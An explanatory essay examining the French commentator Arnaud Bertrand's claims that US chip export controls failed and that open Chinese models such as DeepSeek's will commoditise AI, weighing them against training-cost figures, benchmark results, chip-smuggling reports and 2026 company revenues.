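# Arnaud Bertrand on DeepSeek, US chip export controls and the AI race

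## Who Arnaud Bertrand is, and what DeepSeek and the chip controls are

Arnaud Bertrand is a French entrepreneur who comments on China and US policy towards it, mainly on X and in a Substack newsletter. He turned to artificial intelligence in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, released a model roughly as good as the best that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then sold. Bertrand saw this as a sign that US export controls on advanced chips were failing. In April 2026 he went further, arguing that there is no AI race between the United States and China for anyone to win.

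### An entrepreneur who writes about China

Bertrand made his career in internet business. In 2009 he founded HouseTrip, a website for renting holiday homes, with Junjun Chen, whom he had met at the hotel school in Lausanne. By 2015 the site listed 300,000 properties in 20,000 destinations, according to Startupticker's *TripAdvisor buys HouseTrip*, but its competitor Airbnb had outgrown it. The founders had left in September 2014, when the company laid off about 30% of its staff, according to TravelMole's *TripAdvisor snaps up vacation rental site HouseTrip* (2016). TripAdvisor bought HouseTrip in 2016 for an undisclosed sum. Investors had put in around €54 million, and Tech.eu's *Tripadvisor acquires holiday rental website HouseTrip for an undisclosed sum* guessed that the sale was not a great result for them. Bertrand also founded Me & Qi, an English-language site on traditional Chinese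 medicine.

Bertrand has no background in AI research and does not claim one. In a January 2025 video interview, transcribed in GoTranscript's *DeepSeek's AI Model Challenges U.S. Tech Giants*, the hosts introduced him as he describes himself, an "entrepreneur who tweets too much". When they asked whether DeepSeek was hiding the true number of its chips, he replied that he could not say, but that AI researchers could check by trying to reproduce the method in DeepSeek's paper.

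Bertrand's statements and writing are plainly sympathetic to China. In April 2023 he took the Chinese side in an online debate, "Is the Chinese System Better than the American System", organised by the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, an American nonprofit. His opponent was Adrian Zenz, a Washington-based researcher known for his work on Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where the US and other governments accuse Beijing of detaining Uyghurs en masse. Zhou (2023) reported in the state-owned *China Daily* that Bertrand argued a narrower case than the debate's title suggests. He said the Chinese system grew out of China's own history and "doesn't fit or pretend to fit other countries". That summer he told Xinhua, the state news agency, that he regarded showing a different picture of the country as "his duty" (*It's totally unfair to see China only through negative lens*, 2023).

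Bertrand expects to be called an apologist for China. He opens his essay on Chinese poverty reduction, listed on American Affairs' author page *Arnaud Bertrand*, with old praise for Chinese government and remarks that a reader today would attribute it to a "China apologist" or a "shill". In December 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper wrote favourably about his account of six weeks in Xinjiang. The account's title calls the region the place about which people have lied the most in the world, according to People's Daily Online's *Pour Arnaud Bertrand, commentateur français…* (2026).

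Chinese state media find him useful, which is a reason to check his facts but does not settle whether he is right about chips. In his Substack essay *There is no AI race* (2026), he rejects the partisan label and describes defaulting to "team China" as another form of the mistake he sees in Washington. But he also credits China with an "infinitely better posture" towards AI than the United States has.

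### What the export controls restrict

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, thousands of chips run for weeks, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Inference is the process by which the finished model computes an answer to a user's question. Compute is the computing power used for training or inference. Companies rely on graphics processing units, or GPUs, for both, and the American firm Nvidia is the leading designer of them. Training a large model takes many chips joined by very fast connections, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Inference can run on smaller groups of chips and depends more on fast memory than on raw calculating speed.

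This difference shaped the chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the US rules. The Biden administration issued the first broad set of rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China chips above certain limits on computing speed and connection speed, and restricted the equipment Chinese firms could use to make such chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 exceeded the limits, so the company made the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, and sold it legally in China until Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. Its next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, was much slower at computing but well suited to inference.

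Some of the rules restrict how buyers use chips. Chinese firms may not put US chips into supercomputers above certain thresholds, even where the chip itself needs no licence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, cited this rule in *The H20 Problem* when it objected to a pending shipment of more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It judged that Tencent had very likely broken the rule already, and that DeepSeek had probably done so with the machine that trained its V3 model. If so, part of DeepSeek's success reflects weak enforcement rather than rules that fail even when obeyed.

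The official purpose was to hold China back in a few technologies with military uses. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, summarised the Biden administration's stated aim as limiting Chinese firms' ability to manufacture the highest-end chips, including those for AI. Many supporters of the controls describe a broader aim, which is to preserve an American lead in the most capable models by rationing the compute they need. On that view, the controls hurt DeepSeek whatever it manages to build. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who was then director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre, argued in January 2025 that lifting them would be a "huge victory" for China and for DeepSeek, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip exports…*.

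Whether the controls failed depends on what they were meant to do. Patel and his co-authors called them a failure in September 2023, sixteen months before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, largely because of what Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC could already manufacture. Bertrand's evidence in 2025 was the quality of a Chinese model. A country might make poor chips and good models, or the reverse, so each claim needs its own evidence.

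In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to extend the export controls worldwide through its AI Diffusion Framework, which would have used American dominance in chips and cloud services to regulate access to compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) called it the most comprehensive attempt of its kind to date. The Trump administration dropped the framework days before it was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but kept the controls on China.

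### V3, R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traced some of DeepSeek's methods to the fund in testimony to a US House committee. Such funds intensively research unorthodox ways to run data centres faster and more efficiently, and Allen saw the same habits in how DeepSeek develops its models. In the January interview, Bertrand offered a more political explanation, pointing out that Beijing had recently capped pay in finance, which made research more attractive to gifted graduates. He did not press the point, and called the timing "an interesting coincidence". Allen's account is more direct because it connects particular skills at the fund with particular features of the models.

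In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, with a detailed technical paper. Specialists noticed the low training cost that the company reported. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. It was a reasoning model, trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which makes a model slower but much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced the approach to the public with its o1 model, and Bertrand told his interviewers that R1 equalled or beat o1 on almost all benchmarks.

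Bertrand got the order of events slightly wrong. He says V3 came first, then o1, then R1 "right behind". OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and fully released it in early December, before V3 appeared. DeepSeek therefore took between six weeks and four months to catch up, depending on whether one counts from the full release or the preview. That is still fast, but slower than Bertrand suggests.

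DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell what it covers. A model released this way is called open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it without the maker's permission. Bertrand, like many people, calls such models open source, though the term implies more openness than DeepSeek provided, because the company did not release the data it used to train the model. Someone who downloads the model sees hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read its knowledge or biases from them, so Bertrand's claim that "you can see what's in the model" is not quite true.

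Bertrand's practical point about censorship is sounder. Critics complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored its answers, and he agreed that the version on the company's website did, because it was hosted in China and subject to Chinese law. But anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to behave differently, even, in his example, to produce anti-China propaganda. Users of a closed model can't do this because it runs only on its owner's servers.

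By 27 January, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Bertrand gave his interview while this was happening. He said he had just looked at his portfolio, where Nvidia was down 12%, and found it "quite depressing". He attributed the fall to DeepSeek casting doubt on the assumption that better models simply require more chips. Days earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

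That evening Trump called DeepSeek a "positive development" and a "wake-up call" for the American technology industry, according to CNN's *Trump DOJ Fires Officials Who Prosecuted Him* (2025). Two days later Democracy Now!'s *DeepSeek vs. Silicon Valley* (2025) presented the story as a Chinese start-up overtaking American AI at a fraction of the cost. CSIS describes the fall in technology shares as brief, and ChatGPT soon regained its lead in the app rankings. But by then, as Allen told the House committee, many commentators in both countries had concluded that the export controls had failed. Allen granted that view some merit but rejected the further claim that high-performance AI does not need large numbers of advanced US chips.

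### Bertrand's texts on AI

Bertrand has set out his position in five main texts and appearances:

- 27 January 2025: the video interview, in which he explains DeepSeek's releases and argues that the export controls pushed Chinese engineers towards more efficient methods.
- Late January 2025: a post on X in which Bertrand asks how OpenAI will make money once a competitor gives a similar product away. It survives in an undated repost, but he refers in it to the events of "these past few days".
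- 23 May 2025: a column for the business news site bne IntelliNews, Bertrand's *US criminalises using non-US AI microchips anywhere in the world* (2025), on US measures against Huawei's Ascend chips.
- 24 April 2026: "There is no AI race", his fullest statement on the subject. Substack shows non-subscribers only the opening, but a reader posted the whole text the same day to Nexa, a public mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic University of Turin.
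- 20 October 2026: Bertrand's *What's left for us after AI?* (2026), an essay on how Chinese philosophers think about AI, also for paying subscribers after a long opening.

Bertrand already favored openness in the interview, as he does in the later texts. One of the hosts asked whether the dangers of AI, including systems more intelligent than people, might justify keeping models closed. Bertrand replied that he saw more drawbacks in the closed approach. He said AI would be "extremely disruptive" either way, and he would rather that anyone could influence its development than leave the decisions to a small group of billionaires. His argument is about who holds power over the technology, and it does not address the risk behind the host's question, which is that people who want to do harm can also download a capable open model, and its maker cannot take it back.

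Bertrand's column of May 2025 is his most detailed comment on the chip rules themselves. He wrote that a Chinese company would now be breaking US law if it used a Chinese-made Ascend chip inside China, even with no connection to the United States. He said the US government could add the company to the Entity List, its register of foreign firms that American suppliers may not serve without a licence, and could prosecute its executives. He also wrote that anyone who ran a Chinese model on Nvidia chips faced "consequences". He concluded that, in practice, the world is allowed to use only Nvidia chips and to run only American models on them, with everything else "outlawed".

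His conclusion is broader than the measures he describes. A ban on Huawei's Ascend chips does not cover other makers' chips, including those of Nvidia's American rival AMD, and a warning about Chinese models does not apply to French or Canadian ones. His forecast does not depend on this exaggeration. He argued that if Washington claims authority over chips that Chinese companies make and use at home, China's only strategic option is to separate its technology and finance from the United States faster, until such sanctions lose their effect. He wrote that it was "far from certain" that the policy would work in America's favour.

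## The argument that export controls have failed

Someone who says the export controls have failed may mean that they had no effect, that they slowed China without stopping it, or that they made China stronger. Many supporters would accept that the controls only slow China. The claim that they made China stronger is much harder to prove, because Chinese companies would have to be better off now than if they had been able to buy all the American chips they wanted.

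Bertrand first made the harder claim, that the controls backfired. In the January 2025 interview transcribed by GoTranscript, he argued that DeepSeek's model was so efficient because Chinese engineers, without the latest chips, had to "come up with simply better technology". In his April 2026 essay, he argued more simply that Washington built the controls to keep China from catching up and China has caught up, so the policy has "already factually failed". He did not discuss whether the controls delayed China. He did repeat that they backfired, because they "helped create" a rival that he considers as good as the American models and independent of American chips.

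The two versions together rest on four premises: DeepSeek needed very little money or compute, scarcity made it efficient, China has caught up, and China no longer needs American chips.

### What V3 cost to train

Bertrand told his interviewers that DeepSeek had trained V3 for $5.5 million, while OpenAI spends about $5 billion a year, "so 100 times less basically". The first figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in which the company multiplied 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The company stated plainly that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

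Dividing $5 billion by $5.576 million gives about 900, so Bertrand understated the ratio. More seriously, he compared the cost of one training run with everything a large company spends in a year, including salaries, failed experiments and the computing used to answer users' questions.

Comparing individual training runs gives a smaller but still impressive saving. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on the faster H100 and performed no better than V3. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost between four and nine times as much to train as V3.

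DeepSeek's figure is also believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or fragment of a word). Because of this design, called mixture of experts, each training step takes much less computation than the model's size suggests. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training compute to a model of V3's design and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported. This supports Bertrand on the cost, but it weakens his claim that DeepSeek had "kind of destroyed" the assumption that more chips make better models, because V3 used about as much compute as the existing formulas predict.

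DeepSeek also had far more chips than it used for that run, if reports at the time were right. The interviewers played Bertrand a clip of Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, alleging that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about. Bertrand answered "I can't say" and suggested that researchers try to reproduce the paper. His caution was sensible, but reproducing the paper could only confirm the hours for one run, not how many other chips the company owned. Amodei, who had repeated the H100 figure, corrected it to 50,000 chips of mixed types (H100s, H800s and H20s) worth around $1 billion. He relied on the research firm SemiAnalysis and said he could not be certain. DeepSeek could have bought many of those chips legally, and Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. Amodei guessed that the major American labs had only two or three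 times as many. If those numbers are right, Bertrand was wrong to say that DeepSeek did not "have a lot of compute".

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Two days after Bertrand's interview, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) also credited the controls. It argued that engineers with unlimited computing power feel little pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed by filling more buildings with chips. The think tank, whose donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, made its argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

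Some of DeepSeek's engineering looks like a response to the controls. To make up for the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek wrote software for V3 that kept the chips calculating while they exchanged results, which hid most of the delay. It took the idea further in V4. But the company also saved compute by using less precise 8-bit numbers, compressing the memory a model needs while it answers, and using mixture of experts, which Google had adopted years earlier without any shortage of chips. Those methods help on any hardware, so labs with plenty of chips have good reason to want them too.

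Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 arrived roughly a year after the American models he compared it with, and he judged it weaker by a factor of about two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. He concluded that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models 7 to 10 months older at much lower cost, and that what was new was that a Chinese company had got there first. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls. His conclusion also depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which he called a guess. His own team's published estimate from 2020 was about 1.7 times a year for better algorithms alone. At that rate, the cost would be expected to fall only three- or fourfold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend.

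Bertrand had listed scarce funding among the pressures on Chinese labs, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His remark is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its American competitors. The chip shortage could have taught DeepSeek's engineers good habits and still have hurt the company overall.

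The controls made DeepSeek stronger only if the gain in efficiency outweighed the loss of chips. The model a lab can train depends roughly on its compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. If scarcity doubled DeepSeek's efficiency but left it with a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have bought, it would have two fifths of the effective compute it could have had. Neither Bertrand nor Brookings estimates the gain or the loss. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American labs can apply them to much larger clusters.

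Brookings has a better argument about the long run. It expected that China would eventually make its own leading chips, and that Chinese engineers would by then be in the habit of using hardware efficiently. This version of the scarcity argument depends more on Huawei's chips than on DeepSeek's models.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, while Bertrand was writing his essay. He called it "competitive" with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on most benchmarks, and linked to DeepSeek's own release page.

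DeepSeek made a more modest claim. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4 Pro, the larger of two versions, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessors of the models Bertrand names. V4 Pro beat all three on only 1 of 22 benchmarks. On two more, DeepSeek gives scores for only two of the American models, and V4 Pro beat both. On another nine, it came within three percentage points of the best American score in the paper. By DeepSeek's own figures, it is fair to call V4 Pro "competitive" on most benchmarks if it is compared with the older models. The company still judged that on reasoning it was about three to six months behind the frontier.

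The US government measured a larger gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with the original GPT-5. It ran nine benchmarks, and six of them show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
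| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | translating programs between languages | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 does well on familiar mathematics and science tests and much worse on PortBench, whose questions CAISI has never published, and on a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and the test questions can leak into its training data. CAISI combined all nine results into one score, which gave GPT-5.5 more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task. The agency has an obvious institutional interest in the subject, but it chose its benchmarks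 before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Its measurement is better evidence than the release page Bertrand cited, and it contradicts his statement that China had caught up by 24 April.

He came closer to being right in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages and other user interfaces. Only those two models placed above it on a broader ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, titled his assessment "China has caught up in frontier AI".

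Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI, reports that it never reached the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the best American models reached it 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These tests are narrow, but cyberattack is one of the abilities that most worry the governments behind the controls.

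The British institute had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models in general, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. American companies have released stronger models since the summer, and in December 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. But Amodei's argument implied that China should fall further behind, and it has not. In January 2025 he expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only temporarily, until training runs grew. Eighteen months later a Chinese company had the third-best model on a leading index.

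Some of that progress may depend on American models. Anthropic, a competitor, has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Axios reports that the alleged campaigns involved millions of exchanges. If the accusation is true, it helps explain how Chinese labs stay close behind, since chip controls don't stop distillation and a lab that learns this way needs another lab to reach the frontier first.

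### Which chips V4 runs on, and which trained it

Bertrand found V4's hardware more striking than its scores. He wrote that the model had "zero dependency" on CUDA, the Nvidia software that developers have built most AI programs on, and that it "runs entirely on Huawei Ascend chips". He concluded from this that China could now release frontier models on "entirely domestic silicon".

DeepSeek's paper contradicts this. The company tested V4's method for overlapping calculation and communication on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary inference, and published the CUDA version of the code. CAISI evaluated the model on Nvidia's H200 and B200. V4 therefore runs on either company's chips. This is still an achievement, because a Chinese business that cannot buy from Nvidia can serve the model on Huawei's hardware.

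Running a finished model on Ascend chips does not mean that DeepSeek trained it on them. V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, and training at that scale requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks. The paper's Ascend results concern inference and the generation of practice text during later training. DeepSeek calls its own machines "our GPU cluster" and Huawei's chips NPUs, which hints, but does not prove, that the cluster does not use Huawei chips.

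Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, provided stronger evidence. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100, and Washington restricts its sale to China. Before training, software fills a model with starting values, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. The researchers recovered those traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older generation. The researchers confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model.

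The method identifies the chips that created the starting values, and a company could in principle create them on one machine and train on another. That would be odd, and the simplest explanation is that Blackwell chips also did the training. Either way, the result is very hard to reconcile with V4 having been developed without Nvidia chips.

Some evidence supports Bertrand. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on a large Huawei Ascend system, adjusting all of their parameters. Post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, is still training, so Ascend chips can now do more than inference. This stage usually takes less computing than the earlier one. For V3 it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours, although the share has grown since labs began training models to reason.

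### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips on a scale that few defenders of the controls expected. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a million might be physically difficult to smuggle. If SemiAnalysis is right, he badly underestimated how many restricted chips could reach China.

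Companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Brookings identified this weakness, along with the black market, in January 2025. To restrict such rentals, the US introduced a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access…* (November 2026).

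The leaks support Bertrand's verdict that the controls have failed, but they undermine his explanation. Controls that let through something like a million chips have failed at their most basic task, whatever the cause. But if the best Chinese models were built with Nvidia's newest hardware, their quality is no evidence that Chinese labs can do without it. Nor do the models show that scarcity leads to better engineering, since their makers had more chips than the rules intended. Bertrand could reasonably reply that a policy nobody can enforce is a bad policy, but that is a different argument from his claim that China has a complete AI industry of its own, "top to bottom".

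Moonshot seems to think the chips matter a great deal. The company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). That is only a forecast, and Chinese labs may find other data centres to rent or other smugglers, as they have before. If Moonshot keeps releasing models at its present pace using Huawei's chips, Bertrand's claim about domestic chips will look much stronger than it did in April 2026.

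## The argument that open models will make AI a cheap commodity

If Chinese models stay close behind the American ones and cost little or nothing, American AI companies could struggle to make money even if the export controls worked perfectly. Bertrand made this argument on X in late January 2025, days after R1 came out. He thought people asking how DeepSeek would make money from a free model should instead be asking how OpenAI would make money.

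### Why OpenAI's data centres could become a liability

Bertrand acknowledged that OpenAI and its partners might spend only a fraction of the $500 billion they had announced for Stargate. But he argued that OpenAI would still have to earn the money back by selling something that DeepSeek gave away. He expected developers to build their products on DeepSeek's model, which would make it a standard and draw in more developers.

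OpenAI would then have two bad options. It could cut its prices, but DeepSeek charged only 3% as much for access through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. At that price OpenAI could never recover the cost of its data centres. Or it could build better models, which DeepSeek would match in "days or weeks" (in practice, it has taken months). Meanwhile, people could run DeepSeek's smaller versions on their own hardware. Bertrand compared OpenAI to "IBM in the late 1970s", which sold large central computers just as personal computers arrived.

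His price comparison was about right. DeepSeek listed R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI listed o1 at $60, so DeepSeek's price was a little under 4% of OpenAI's.

His point about personal computers is weaker. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a gaming PC. The smaller versions were Alibaba and Meta models that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's answers, and they were less capable. The best open models have since grown. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most people who use such a model will still need somebody's data centre to run it, so free weights mainly increase the number of companies that can sell the service.

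IBM launched its own personal computer in 1981 and set the standard for the industry, but other firms copied the machine and most of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel. That fits Bertrand's forecast for OpenAI, but it conflicts with the theory he published fifteen months later. According to that theory, the layers beneath the applications should have lost their profits, and those layers include Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processor.

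### Electricity and the five layers

In his April 2026 essay, Bertrand compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that every industry ended up using. He asked readers to imagine that in 1890 the United States had put export controls on Edison's dynamos and spent the next century reserving the light bulb for its allies. Everyone would have been poorer, he argued, Americans above all, because companies such as GE, Whirlpool and RCA got rich by selling electrical goods to a world that was busy electrifying. (Supporters of the controls answer that AGI would be nothing like electricity, which is a separate dispute.)

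Bertrand bases his economic argument on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Bertrand expects the first four to be largely commoditised, with competing suppliers offering much the same thing and prices falling towards cost, as he says happened with railways and telephone networks. He expects the lasting profits to go to companies that build on top of these layers, as Apple did on mobile networks and Google and Amazon did on the internet. He calls this pattern "essentially a law". If he is right, Washington is making a double mistake, because American money is going into layers that will stop being profitable while American restrictions shrink the market for applications, where the profits will be.

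Huang doesn't draw this conclusion. Bertrand links to an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and in *Jensen Huang*, Patel asks whether Nvidia will be commoditised. Huang replies that Nvidia's part of the work is "insanely hard" and adds, "I don't think that gets commoditized." He has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's accounts have supported him so far. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the company kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, a higher margin than utilities have.

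Nvidia's position could still weaken. Patel pointed out that Google's TPU chips had trained two of the three leading models, Claude and Gemini, and that 60% of Nvidia's revenue came from five huge customers with the skill to write their own replacements for CUDA. But free models help Nvidia, because anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it. When one layer of the stack becomes cheap, the profit can move to the layers below it as well as those above. In July 2026 Nvidia joined Meta, Microsoft and even OpenAI in publishing an open letter about open source. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) covered the letter and asked whether the companies meant it.

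Bertrand's historical examples also support his argument less clearly than he suggests. GE sold generators and turbines to power companies as well as light bulbs to households, so it was partly a supplier of the lower layers. GE set up RCA in 1919, with the US Navy's encouragement, largely to keep important radio technology out of British hands, which is close to the policy he calls "batshit insane". Apple did get rich by selling to the whole world, but it sold a closed product at a high price. Its success supports the case against restricting sales but does little to support giving the product away.

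The cases do support a narrower rule, that companies in a lower layer lose their margins when customers can easily switch to an equivalent. One power station's electricity is as good as another's, and evidence from the 2026 market can help show whether the same is true of AI models.

### What customers paid for in 2026

Cheap Chinese models have spread widely. *Two Loops*, by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Chinese labs charge far less than their foreign competitors and that developers have made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* estimates that Chinese models offer roughly 90% of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing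 open models. That figure excludes closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude, which nobody can download, and downloads bring in no revenue by themselves.

Bertrand thought DeepSeek was "probably" trying to make OpenAI's business model obsolete. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also supports this guess. It lists the aim of undermining the American labs' revenue as one of five reasons for China's open releases, alongside cheaper training and the pursuit of prestige.

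His best evidence that restrictions hurt the country that imposes them came in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for a few weeks. Within days, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model that any business could use across borders. Lawfare, an American legal affairs site, reported that Rio de Janeiro's city government then published its own model, built on Qwen. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before the ban, but the ban made it much easier to promote.

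OpenAI's finances look at first like the outcome he predicted. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below its internal target. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the previous quarter. It has also cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and is struggling to reach even that. People who doubted in January 2025 that OpenAI could earn a return on its data centres still have good reason to doubt it.

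Free models don't seem to be the cause, though. The poor reception of GPT-6.2, which press reports blame, can't explain most of the two flat months because OpenAI released it only on 17 November. Forlini points to strong competition from Google and Anthropic, which also sell closed models. The one open competitor she names, Amazon's Ergo, had been out for only a few days. $50 billion is also more than ten times what OpenAI took in during 2024, when DeepSeek was barely known.

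Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Bertrand's argument. It sells closed models, mostly to businesses, the customers best able to save money by running a free model instead. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). In November it raised $81 billion in the largest flotation on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. By 4 December its shares were 45% above the offer price, implying a value of nearly $2.2 trillion.

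Share prices reflect only investors' expectations, which Bertrand argues are too high because investors believe AGI is imminent. Revenue is better evidence. Huxiu also reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Customers evidently cared which model was better and paid for the difference, which they would hardly have done if they treated models as interchangeable.

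Both sets of facts make sense if models become commodities with a delay. A lab can charge a premium for the best model until a cheap one catches up, and by then it needs a better one to sell. Power companies couldn't do this because they had no better electricity to offer every few months. Bertrand's forecast would come true if progress slowed or cheap models closed the gap with the best ones, so the labs' profits depend on neither happening soon.

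The argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to give away their best work. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. But Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect security reviews for frontier models and a ban on releasing the most sensitive ones abroad. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, agrees with Bertrand that the country that spreads its technology will do better, and hopes that country will be the United States.

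### Censorship that survives the download

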